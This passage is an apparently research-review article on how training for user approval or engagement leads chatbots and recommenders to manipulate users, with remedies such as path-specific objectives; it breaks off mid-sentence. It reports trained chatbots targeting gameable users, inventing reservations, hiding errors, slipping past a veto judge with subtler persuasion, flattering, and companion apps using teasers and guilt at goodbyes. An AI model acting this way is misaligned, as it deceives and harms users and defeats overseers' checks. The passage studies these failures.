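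If 2% of users are gameable, raising their average rating from 4.30 to 6.50 adds only

0.02 × (6.50 − 4.30) = 0.044 points

to the average for all users. A firm that tracked only this average would probably not notice. Training can still pick up the tactic because it learns from individual conversations. The blog post argues that the number of conversations with gameable users matters more than their share. If that's right, a service with a million conversations a day could learn from the 1,000 that involve gameable users even if those users account for only 0.1% of the total.

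Describing users as gullible may have made them too easy to identify, so the experimenters tried other cues in populations where half the users were gameable. In one version, the notes showed that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to tell them apart faster than it had from notes about gullibility. In two harder versions without notes, it had to rely on subtle differences in users' messages or on how they responded to its first reply. In those versions, 75% of its conversations with gameable users and 20% of its conversations with other users were harmful.

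The ratings in the table give a rough idea of how sure a chatbot must be before exploitation pays. Encouraging a gameable user gains 8.61 − 4.30 = 4.31 points compared with the original behaviour, and encouraging another user loses 6.79 − 1.42 = 5.37. If p is the chance that the user is gameable, encouragement raises the expected rating when

4.31p > 5.37(1 − p),

which requires p above about 55%. If half the users are gameable, a slight hint is enough. If 2% are, the hint must be about 60 times as common among gameable users as among the others. Detailed notes might provide such a strong signal. The results with subtle cues don't show that a chatbot could pick out a 2% minority from those cues alone.

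### Two remedies that mostly failed

Williams and colleagues first tried to preserve the chatbot's safety training by adding examples from public datasets of safer and less safe replies to every round of training. This reduced harm slightly in some settings, but it wasn't very effective, even when the safety examples made up 75% of the training data.

They then had GPT-4o-mini veto harmful conversations before the chatbot could train on them. In different versions, they gave GPT-4o-mini a short instruction, a written set of principles or a five-point scale of harm. In another, they used the vetoed conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them. The vetoes often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best.

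In therapy talk and politics, the judge caught most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot learned from the ones that remained. If mildly indulgent replies get better ratings than cautious ones, training can make the chatbot more indulgent than any reply the judge allowed into the data. In therapy talk, the share of conversations the judge vetoed eventually rose to almost 100%.

In the booking setting, the judge missed subtler manipulation. The vetoes stopped the chatbot from lying about reservations, so it learned to talk people out of making them. In one example, a user wants a pass to a film festival but worries that reading subtitles will be tiring. The original chatbot admits to a technical problem, and the chatbot trained without vetoes invents dates and a price. The one trained with vetoes agrees that subtitles can be tiring and suggests trying a shorter film or a trailer first.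 It never mentions the error, although the experimenters had told the judge that hiding errors counted as deception. The new tactic may be worse for the user, who would probably discover a false reservation eventually but might never suspect that the chatbot had talked them out of making one.

### Why standard tests missed the change

The experimenters also gave the chatbots three public tests, on which higher scores are worse. The first measures how much a model's accuracy shifts when a user suggests that an answer is right or wrong. The second measures how much the model's feedback on a piece of work changes when the user claims to like it, dislike it or have written it. The third gives the model unfinished sentences and measures how often at least one of 25 completions is toxic.

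| Chatbot | Shifted answers | Shifted feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, with safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Advice on actions | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

The chatbot that targeted 2% of users scored slightly better than the original on all three tests. Its harmful behaviour depended on signs that a user could be manipulated, and the test questions contained none. The booking chatbot's scores didn't change, because a test of toxic language can't detect a false claim that a reservation was made. Adding safety data improved the therapy chatbot's scores considerably but didn't prevent the harm, so the better scores could give a developer false confidence.

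In a discussion below the blog post, the researchers guessed that adding the character traits of gameable users to the test questions would reveal much more sycophancy and toxicity. But testers would have to know which cue to add, and an outside auditor would have little reason to try one such as a favourite colour.

### Did the chatbots discover a compulsive tactic?

These experiments do well on the comparison test. The same chatbot gave the two Mateos opposite advice, and the gullible Mateo's notes mattered because gameable users had rewarded different replies during training. The colour experiment is even clearer, because liking red has nothing to do with wanting encouragement to gamble, so the chatbot could have learned that connection only from the ratings.

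They also largely pass the novelty test, because the chatbot wrote its replies word by word and had no ready-made option to deceive. Still, the experimenters created a tool that never worked and users who rewarded harmful replies. They acknowledge that it was unrealistic for the tool always to fail and for good experiences always to follow harmful actions. The original model had also learned from a vast amount of human writing, including flattery and excuses. Training taught the model when such language would be rewarded, but the model probably didn't have to invent it.

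The weakness test gives a mixed result. In therapy conversations, the chatbot exploits the user's desire for approval at a moment of temptation, but in the booking setting it exploits the user's lack of information, which would affect even a perfectly disciplined person.

None of these tactics is compulsive as defined here, because the chatbot wasn't rewarded for prolonging use. A user could give a top rating to a false booking confirmation and leave at once, or give a poor rating after spending an hour trying to get a straight answer. Conversations lasted only one or two turns. The experimenters also tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training was unstable and harm didn't increase significantly. The study shows that approval training can produce manipulation aimed at particular users, but it doesn't show whether training on session length would do the same.

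The chatbot's written reasoning doesn't settle whether it was trying to manipulate anyone. When the experimenters asked it to plan its replies in a private scratchpad, it usually justified harmful advice as good for the user and rarely wrote about exploiting a weakness. Williams and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, but warn that such text may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply.

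### Training on sales, votes and likes

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to please an audience in three other settings. The models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts based on real products, candidates and news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two versions, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version that most of the audience preferred. A second method also trained it to predict the reasons the audience wrote for its choices.

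With the second method, the trained models beat the originals in all three settings, by between 0.5 and 7.5 percentage points above an even split. GPT-4o then checked their messages for harmful content:

| Behaviour | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.91% → 1.27% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaigns | 26.69% → 29.87% | 23.02% → 24.97% |
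| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.70% → 7.23% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.60% → 1.86% | 0.98% → 1.37% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66% → 4.79% | 7.78% → 5.53% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The tenth, Llama's rate of disinformation on social media, fell by more than a quarter.

The paper's summary makes the effects sound larger and more closely linked than they were. The 188.6% increase in disinformation it reports was a rise from 1.66% to 4.79% for Qwen. It also sets a 6.3% gain in sales beside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the detailed results show that these figures come from different training methods. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism.

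Deception also can't explain most of the improvement in sales. Llama's rate of misrepresentation rose by 0.32 percentage points, while its share of wins rose by 5.93 points. Even if every additional misleading pitch had turned a certain loss into a win, those pitches would account for only about a twentieth of the gain. The model must have become more persuasive mainly in other ways, and the false claims may have been a by-product.

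El and Zou checked the sales gain with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product description in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. This is good evidence that persuasion learned from a simulated audience can work on humans, but it doesn't show that people were responding to the false claims.

### Approval from real people

Williams and colleagues didn't train on real users, because repeated rounds would have been expensive and possibly unethical. They point instead to a user study by Wen and others in which training on human feedback led models to mislead people judging their answers to factual and coding questions. Those models had no information about the individual judge, so the study supports the general risk of feedback gaming but not the finding that models target particular users.

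A model can also be trained on real engagement without showing people any of its replies. *RLNVR* (Krishnan and Evans, 2025) describes a prototype that writes posts for the social network Bluesky. It rewards a draft for resembling posts that did well there relative to their authors' usual engagement. A draft with a similarity of 0.8 to a post with a success score of 0.9 would get a reward of 0.72. This reward favours tactics that people already use, so the model is less likely to discover new ones than it would be with live feedback.

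*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) uses reactions from a working chatbot service. Its reward model predicts whether a user will give a reply a "Love" reaction, a rare response that tends to go with longer-term retention. Across ten past updates, the predicted and actual rates of these reactions had a correlation of 0.95. The paper still recommends separate checks for helpfulness, accuracy and safety, because the reward model mainly captures positive tone. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) notes that this approach produced a gain in live use but also created pressure towards reward hacking, meaning higher scores without the intended improvement. It proposes predicting several kinds of user behaviour separately so developers can see which one a model is exploiting.

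Another production team, described in *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), decided against training directly on such signals. It had models that predicted whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation. Both predictions agreed well with the team's usual measure of quality, but they had biases that a chatbot could exploit. Users often gave no thumbs-up to a clarifying question but gave one to the final answer, so the thumbs-up model scored long answers above useful questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when people exchange compliments, so the model scored flattery too highly. After an unsuccessful experiment, the team used the predictions only as extra scores for ranking sampled replies. This may still favour flattering replies, but probably less than training the chatbot directly on the predictions would.

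## Do chatbots in use show learned tactics for keeping people talking?

Chai Research runs an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. It relied on predictions of user behaviour more heavily than the CharacterFlywheel team did. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company trained a model to predict whether a user would keep talking, then used it to choose the chatbot's replies.

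### Choosing replies that continue the conversation

The chatbot was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Chai had fine-tuned it on novels and other literature, because training on ordinary dialogue made it bland. Chai then trained a smaller model, the reward model, on logged conversations. A reply counted as a success if the user sent another message and as a failure if the conversation ended there. A stricter version of this label required two more messages. A different label counted a reply as a failure if the user pressed a button to replace it.

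At each turn, the chatbot drafted four replies and the app showed the one with the highest score. The chatbot itself didn't change, so this method could only promote things it already wrote. The effect can still be large. Suppose one draft in ten ends on a teaser, and the reward model always prefers teasers. The chance that at least one of four drafts contains a teaser is

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%,

so users see teasers more than three times as often as the chatbot drafts them. With 16 drafts, which Chai also tried, the figure would be 81%.

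Irvine and colleagues gave separate groups of new users the chatbot with one of three reward models, or with none, for 30 days. The changes compared with no reward model were:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

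These gains are relative, so if 10% of users would otherwise have been active on day 30, the best version would raise that to about 13%.

The first reward model lengthened conversations most but raised return visits least. The second barely lengthened conversations but raised return visits twice as much as the first. Much of the gain in retention may therefore have come from filtering out poor replies rather than from prolonging conversations. The combined version's lead over the second is too small to mean much, since each retention figure has a margin of about 4.5 points.

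The labels depended only on the next one or two messages, which makes the reward model close to a myopic learner. Chai never trained it on return visits. But the company compared promising versions by how many users were still active after 30 days, and that comparison is an outer loop with a much longer horizon.

This is the clearest case of a live chatbot tuned for engagement, and it does well on the comparison test because the same chatbot ran with and without each reward model. However, the paper doesn't analyse the content of the winning replies, which may have been funnier, more flirtatious or asked more questions. Factors unrelated to tactics also affect conversation length. For example, adding one second of delay shortened conversations by 3%.

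### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o that flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that this unwanted behaviour followed an update that combined a new reward signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

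The launch process then selected the sycophantic version. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, judging by ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead because users had responded well. On the Sunday after the launch, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before every conversation, to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

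Training is the most likely source of this behaviour, since OpenAI can see the reward signals and blames them. But OpenAI calls this an early assessment, and its post doesn't compare the update with a version trained without the user ratings. An emergency change to the prompt quickly reduced the sycophancy, but that doesn't show that the old prompt caused it, and it probably didn't.

The case is evidence of feedback gaming in a real product, of the kind that Williams and colleagues produced with simulated users. It is weaker evidence of a compulsive tactic, because OpenAI's post gives no figures for session length or return visits that would show whether flattery kept anyone talking. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback and that future training would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That change would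 correct flattery only if people tired of it.

### How companion apps respond to goodbyes

A goodbye is a useful place to look for compulsive tactics, because the user has just said they want to stop. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Across three sets of real conversations, the share with a farewell ranged from 11.5% to 23.2%, and longer conversations were more likely to contain one.

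The researchers then tested six companion apps. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges and then sent a stock farewell, such as a remark about logging off. The researchers collected 200 replies to these farewells from each app and judged whether each was an attempt to manipulate the user into staying. Manipulative replies made up 59% of the total for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, had none.

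The paper's headline figure of 37% leaves out Flourish, and the average for all six apps is 31%. The paper's summary refers to "1,200 real farewells", but a language model wrote the user's side of the conversations. The audit therefore measures how the apps treated a new user after a short chat, and long-standing users may get different replies.

To test whether such replies work, De Freitas and his co-authors had 1,161 adults talk to a companion based on GPT-4 for 15 minutes. Each participant then chose a farewell and received either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. They could then leave at once or chat for up to ten more minutes.

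| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Messages sent afterwards in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| The user is leaving too soon | 34% | 0.98 |
| The chatbot will suffer | 21% | 0.93 |
| The user must answer first | 20% | 1.46 |
| The user will miss something | 16% | 3.60 |
| The chatbot physically holds the user back | 13% | 1.59 |
| Neutral goodbye | none | 0.23 |

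The most effective reply was a teaser ending, in which the chatbot accepted the goodbye but added that it wanted to say one more thing. People who received it stayed for 98 seconds on average, compared with 16 seconds after a neutral goodbye.

In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, those who got the teaser rated their curiosity at about 68 out of 100, compared with about 51 for those who got a neutral goodbye. Both groups expected the same enjoyment from continuing, so enjoyment didn't explain why the teaser worked. It worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it didn't depend on a long relationship. The researchers also read 250 conversations from the first experiment that had continued after a manipulative reply. In three-quarters of them, the participant said again that they wanted to leave.

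This is unusually direct evidence for the weakness test, because real people stayed longer without expecting more enjoyment. However, the effect was small in absolute terms, a little over a minute in a single session, and the participants were paid volunteers talking to a chatbot they had never used before. The study does not show that people who see such teasers every night lose control over how long they talk.

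Clingy replies may put people off an app, while teasers may not. In a final experiment, 1,137 people each read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 74 out of 100 for physical restraint and 70 for the suffering chatbot, compared with 46 for a neutral goodbye and 43 for the teaser. A firm that selected replies that lengthened sessions without making people quit would therefore tend to remove the clingy ones and keep the teasers. However, participants only imagined a single exchange, and repeated teasers might irritate them more.

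An offer to continue is a teaser if it holds back part of the answer to get another message. A chatbot that gives a full recipe and then offers to write a shopping list has withheld nothing, but it is using a teaser if it promises to reveal the one trick that makes the recipe work. A chatbot rewarded for continued conversation gets the reward for either ending if the user replies. Ratings might not distinguish the two either, because someone who gets the trick one message later may still be pleased.

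### Training, prompt, persona or interface?

De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the goodbye replies came from optimization, developers' prompts or side effects of fine-tuning. They don't discuss it, but their figures give some reason to doubt that strong optimization for longer conversations shaped these replies, since it should have made the most effective tactic common. Teasers were the most effective tactic but made up only about 6% of all the replies from the five commercial apps, and the two most common tactics were the two least effective. That pattern looks more like a chatbot imitating a needy character than one that has learned what keeps people talking. This evidence isn't conclusive, because guilt might work better on people who have known a chatbot for months than it did on people new to it.

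A chatbot character may be needy because somebody wrote it that way. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, and Character.ai advertises millions of characters created by its users. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Character.ai user who fell in love with a recommended character called "Clingy GF". If such a character begs its user to stay, its author designed the tactic. If the app then recommends the character because people spend longer with it, the app has also selected the tactic, even though the language model has only followed the character's description.

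Chai is the only company in the audit with a published account of engagement training. Its method would label a polite answer to a goodbye a failure, because that answer is usually the last message of a conversation, and would label a teaser a success if it drew another message. The training data therefore contained an incentive to learn teasers, yet Chai had the lowest rate of manipulative replies among the five commercial apps. The company may have changed its method between the 2023 paper and the audit, or its reward model may never have learned this pattern.

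Researchers could check the second possibility, because Irvine and colleagues released models along with their training data. They could give a reward model the same conversation and farewell twice, once with a neutral reply and once with a teaser, and compare the scores. If the teaser consistently scored higher, and a model trained on a different label scored the neutral reply higher, that would be good evidence that engagement training favours this tactic. They could also address the novelty test by letting the chatbot draft its own replies, with no character description or prompt that mentions keeping the user talking.

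Outsiders can't run this comparison for the other apps because they can't see the system prompts or swap one model for another while keeping the character the same. WIRED's *Chatbots Play With Your Emotions to Avoid Saying Goodbye* reports that, according to a Replika spokesperson, the company designed its companion to let users log off easily and it encourages breaks. If that accurately describes the company's intentions, the 31% of Replika's replies that the researchers judged manipulative must have come from somewhere else, such as the training data.

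In *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil liberties organization, Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) reviewed earlier research on manipulative design. They identified 37 patterns that could apply to chatbots, including prolonged conversations and unpredictable behaviour, but their list doesn't show how common each one is. They accept that a chatbot can produce such patterns without any designer intending them, because its words depend on training data, fine-tuning, prompts and the user's own messages. But they argue that differences between platforms indicate that design choices often underlie the patterns.

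The contrast between PolyBuzz and Flourish fits that argument, but it can't isolate the effect of any one design choice, because the apps differ in purpose and characters, and probably in prompts and training too. Luria avoids this difficulty by defining the patterns according to whom they serve. Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, quotes her as including any interaction that nudges the user in a direction that "prioritizes company interest". That standard is workable for criticizing a product, but it doesn't distinguish learned tactics from designed ones.

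The origin of Character.AI's account-deletion message is much easier to trace. When users try to delete their accounts, a pop-up warns that they will lose everything, including "the love that we shared" and their memories together. The message resembles the emotional replies in the goodbye study, but it is fixed interface text that somebody wrote for people about to leave, so it is a designed tactic rather than one a language model discovered in conversation. The company may have kept the message because it did well in an A/B test, but no public evidence shows that.

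UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* quotes Dongwook Yoon, senior author on Shen and colleagues' paper, as blaming deliberate design decisions by some companies for keeping users online. The pop-up is evidence of such design on deletion pages, but it doesn't show where a chatbot's agreeable or clingy replies come from.

### How strong is the evidence of compulsive use?

Shen and colleagues studied 334 Reddit posts and comments in which people described their own use of chatbots as addictive. Of these, 197 mentioned symptoms. The most common was preoccupation (55% of those entries), followed by conflict with work, study or other activities (32%), difficulty managing emotions (24%) and failed attempts to cut down (23%). One person kept deleting and reinstalling the app, and felt chest pain when doing anything else.

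Shen and colleagues found three patterns. In 125 cases, people were absorbed in role-play and invented worlds. In 86, they were attached to a chatbot as a friend or partner, and in 13 they couldn't stop asking questions. The researchers trace all three to the "AI Genie" phenomenon, in which people can get exactly what they want with almost no effort.

That explanation gives learned tactics a small role. Someone who spends all day extending a story about a favourite television character is using a product that follows their instructions. The features that role-players mentioned, such as customizing characters and running many chats at once, are part of the interface. Agreeableness, which came up mostly among people attached to a companion, is more likely to come from training or from the character's description. A Reddit post can't show which of the two is responsible, because its author sees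 only the chatbot's replies.

Shen and colleagues also cite earlier work that lists unpredictable replies among the features that may encourage addictive use. A chatbot's replies vary because the software picks its words partly at random, and users can press a button to get another reply. This creates a variable reward even if nobody trained the chatbot to provide one. At Chai, engagement training reduced requests for another reply by 8 to 9% with each of the three reward models, compared with using none.

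The posts can't show how common compulsive use is, because the researchers searched for words such as "addiction" and "hooked" and then kept only self-reports. They also don't establish a diagnosis, because nobody examined the people who wrote them. The International Classification of Diseases defines gaming disorder as losing control over gaming, putting it ahead of other activities and continuing despite harm, typically over 12 months. A single post seldom covers that long a period.

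Shen and colleagues cite a review that questions whether chatbot addiction is a distinct condition, because it found too little evidence of harmful consequences or impaired functioning. Reports of neglected schoolwork and repeated relapses describe the kind of harm the review found lacking, but they don't establish whether the chatbot caused it. In 22 of the role-play cases, people described maladaptive daydreaming, meaning fantasizing so much that it interferes with daily life, and some had struggled with it long before they installed the app. A chatbot may have made their problem worse, as one of them said it did, or it may have given an existing habit a new outlet. Only a study that followed people from before they began using chatbots could tell which happened.

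## Can the incentive to influence users be taken out of the objective?

Outsiders can rarely tell from a chatbot's replies or a viewer's history whether training produced a tactic. A developer can instead change the training objective so that the system earns no reward by changing its users. The developer then doesn't have to recognize every tactic, but does have to know which effects of a recommendation the objective rewards.

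### Drawing the incentive

A causal influence diagram is a drawing of a decision problem. It has nodes for the learner's decision, for the reward and for whatever else matters, and an arrow means that one node affects another. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, draw one for a recommender that chooses posts and earns reward for clicks. The recommender bases its choice on a model of the user's original opinions. Its choice then reaches the reward by two routes:

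posts → clicks

posts → changed opinions → clicks.

On the short route, people click on posts because the posts interest them, as the designers intended. On the longer route, the posts change the user's opinions in ways that lead to more clicks.

The learner has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable if controlling that variable is a means of getting reward. To test for this incentive on the user's opinions, we take an optimal strategy (one that earns the most reward) and ask whether expected clicks would change if its posts stayed the same but the opinions had developed as they would have under some other posts. The incentive exists if expected clicks would change for every optimal strategy.

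In the two-item app, each showing of item B makes the viewer more likely to click on it. Over ten rounds, the best plan is to show B every time, which produces 6.9 expected clicks. The same ten showings would get only 3.0 if the viewer's chance of clicking on B stayed at its initial 0.3, as it does when the app shows only A, so the learner has an incentive to control the viewer's taste. Over three rounds, the best plan is to show A every time. The viewer's taste for B then doesn't affect the number of clicks, and the incentive disappears.

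Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows this incentive on a variable exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision through that variable to the reward. A recommender might benefit from choosing its users' original opinions, for example, but it has no such incentive on them because no arrow leads from its posts to those opinions. The diagram shows only where an incentive is possible, not how strong it is, and it is the same for three rounds as for ten. Drawing it also requires knowing the causal relationships, and *Incentives from a causal perspective* points out that some incentives can't be inferred without a causal model.

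Everitt and colleagues propose removing the longer route by rewarding the recommender for clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences, instead of for real clicks. The recommender is still rewarded for choosing posts the user would like, but changing the user's opinions no longer affects its reward. This works only if the model correctly predicts what the original user would do. If its training data came mostly from viewers who had already seen B six times, it would predict a 0.9 chance of a click for a new viewer too, and the app would show B. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how each post would do if the user saw it on its own.

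### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turn this idea into a general method. They divide the learner's world into a robust state, which it may use to earn reward, and a delicate state, which it may not use this way. A state is delicate if it is both subtle (it is hard to write a suitable reward for it) and manipulable (deliberate attempts to influence it can easily do harm). Political beliefs are subtle, for example, because it may be unethical for a firm to rank them from best to worst. Other states are subtle because the designers can't describe, enforce or legally reward what they want.

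The method relies on the *path-specific effect*, a concept from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which counts the effects of an action only along chosen routes. Let a be the action under consideration and ā a default action. If Z(a) is the course the delicate state takes after a, and R is the total reward, ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the expected value of

R(a, Z(a)).

The path-specific objective maximizes the expected value of

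R(a, Z(ā)) − R(ā, Z(ā)).

Only the first term affects the learner's choice, because the second is the same whatever the learner does. The first term is the reward for taking action a and following the current policy afterwards, if the delicate state developed as though the learner had taken the default action.

To use the method, a designer draws the diagram, marks the delicate nodes and chooses a default. The designer then uses a simulation to estimate how the delicate state would develop under that default, calculates the reward from that estimate, and trains the learner on that reward. The learner can still observe the real delicate state and respond to it.

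Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate the default course. In the two-item app, with taste as the delicate state and a ten-round plan as a single decision, they could produce these scores:

| How taste is assumed to develop | Example | Score for always showing B | Score for always showing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed state | Stays at 0.3 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| State baseline, a rule for its usual course | Rises by 0.02 a round by itself | 3.9 | 5.0 |
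| Policy baseline, its course under a trusted policy | The app picks A or B at random | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| Ordinary training | Responds to the learner's own choices | 6.9 | 5.0 |

With a fixed state, the app shows A, as its designers would hope. With a random policy as the baseline, B wins narrowly, because random showings would also have raised the viewer's taste for B. The learner has no incentive to change the viewer's taste, since its actions can't alter the course that taste is assumed to take, but it still chooses the item that changes it. If the baseline were a policy of always showing A, B's score would fall back to 3.0. Farquhar and colleagues consider a policy baseline the most principled choice, but in this example the app's choice depends on which policy the designer trusts.

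### Two simulated tests

In the first experiment, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream. The long path earns 1 point because the ice cream melts before the agent arrives. The short path would earn 10, but a person blocks it, and the agent can push that person into a river. An ordinary learner pushes the person in and collects 10 points. With the person's position as the delicate state, the path-specific objective calculates reward as if the person were still in the way, so the short path earns nothing and the agent takes the long one.

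The experimenters then made the agent act at random a tenth of the time. It sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short path, which raised its average reward to 1.43. Farquhar and colleagues regard this flexibility as an advantage, because the agent responds to the accident without having planned it. A feed recommender with the same flexibility could benefit from a change in a user's taste that it had caused by accident.

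The second experiment used Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, where the outer loop, population-based training, had given the recommenders an incentive to make users predictable. Farquhar and colleagues therefore changed the score the outer loop used to rank the recommenders. They treated users' interests as delicate and their loyalty to the site as robust, assuming that a site may build loyalty by giving good service.

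They ran the simulation for 2,000 steps with 100 random seeds. All three ways of estimating the default course reduced the drift in users' interests by similar amounts, with the policy baseline reducing it slightly more. The paper shows the size of the reduction only in a graph. Accuracy barely fell, loyalty changed about as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer. Context swapping, Krueger and colleagues' own remedy, slowed the drift at first but led to more of it by the end. Swapping weakens the incentive without removing it because, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, it moves each learner through a fixed set of copies of the site, so the learner eventually returns to users it has already changed.

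This is good evidence that changing an outer loop's score can reduce a shift the loop would otherwise encourage. But the experimenters knew each simulated user's exact interests and could put the original ones back into the calculation, which no real firm can do.

### Influence without an incentive

Users' interests still drifted under the path-specific objective, and even random recommendations caused some drift. A recommender that predicted well showed people their favourite topics more often, which strengthened their interest in those topics. Removing the incentive to change users doesn't reward the learner for protecting them from this drift.

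The two-item app can fail in the same way, as it can under myopic training. If the objective holds taste fixed at its current level, three exploratory showings of B are enough to make B score 6.0 over the next ten rounds, against 5.0 for A. Holding taste at its original level would avoid this, but the app would then serve an outdated preference.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore claim safety only for a delicate state that is also *stable*, meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm. They compare such a state to a puzzle box that opens when pressed in the right places but survives clumsy handling. They suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable because these already withstand competing pressures. They acknowledge that nobody knows how to prove a state is stable, although a single bad outcome can show that it isn't.

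The assumption that users' tastes stay stable is hard to meet in a feed. In the simulations described earlier, feedback loops pushed tastes to extremes without any planning. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) analyses a bandit algorithm that assumes tastes never change. The paper treats the algorithm's influence on users as an unintended side effect. To limit such influence, a firm would have to measure changes in users' tastes and penalise them directly, as Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*.

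Side effects can even look exactly like manipulation. *Counterfactual Control Incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) examines the remedy proposed in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), an earlier account of these diagrams. Its example is a game that chooses each new player's opponent and is meant to sell weapons. A longsword and an expensive mace are equally good. A player who loses to someone with the mace overrates it, but also begins to learn how to use it.

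The designers could score each match as if the player's opinion of the weapons hadn't changed. To do so, they would need to know what a player would buy after learning to use the mace but without overrating it. The data contain no such player, because players always learn to use the mace and come to overrate it together. A model could therefore fit the data equally well by attributing mace sales to the player's opinion or to the player's new skill. The remedy works only if the model attributes them to opinion. Otherwise, the game would keep matching beginners with opponents who carry the mace.

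A member of the *Agent Incentives* team replied below the post that a learner can still influence a variable without having a control incentive over it. The team had added the word "instrumental" to the name to distinguish a learner's means of earning reward from its side effects. Armstrong answered that the problem was more dangerous than that, because the learner can end up behaving as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable. The team member accepted that there might be subtleties. Farquhar and colleagues later described a similar case, in which the content that most interests a user also happens to radicalize them, and called such side effects an important subject for future work.

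### What the designer has to know

A path-specific objective protects only the states that the designer names, and a compulsive tactic may work through others. If the designer names only taste, the objective still rewards spreading good items thinly, which exploits a user's tolerance for dull ones, and using cliffhangers, which exploit curiosity. The news-site experiment treated loyalty as robust and so left it unprotected, but loyalty could also grow because people form a habit of checking the site.

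The long-horizon learner described earlier chose a clip that would bring 40 seconds of viewing tonight and 50 more tomorrow over one that would bring 60 tonight. If the designer treats the urge to return as delicate, the second day's viewing no longer counts, and the learner picks the 60-second clip instead. That would be a good result if the rejected clip broke off mid-story, but a bad one if it taught the viewer something worth coming back for. To get both cases right, the designer would have to distinguish curiosity about a withheld ending from interest in the subject, which viewing logs don't record.

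Experiments generally can't supply the missing numbers for effects that last longer than one step. Suppose a clip brings a viewer back tomorrow. The objective should count the clicks from that visit but exclude the effect of the additional videos on the viewer's tastes. The designer therefore needs to know how often the viewer would click if they came back but their tastes developed as if they had stayed away. No A/B test can create that combination, but a simulation can, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest that approximations may be possible outside simulations under extra assumptions.

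A commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's post adds that one user produces too few clicks to reveal their original opinions accurately. Firms pool data from many users instead, which blurs the difference between opinions before and after a recommendation. Learning from only one post per user would keep that difference clear but discard most of the data, which could make recommendations much worse.

People may also want a recommender to change their tastes, but a path-specific objective gives it no credit for doing so, even if they asked for the change. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues against preventing all such influence because users often consent to it. Meta-preferences are preferences about one's own preferences, such as a wish to enjoy serious news more. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) suggests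 that Meta could ask people how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month and have its recommenders take the answers into account.

### Short-sighted training with a far-sighted judge

Myopic training requires less modelling, because an objective that counts only immediate results doesn't depend on the user's later preferences. But as described earlier, it can favour clickbait and doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour.

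Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to restore foresight without rewarding long-term plans. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. At each step, the learner chooses the action that maximizes

immediate reward + approval,

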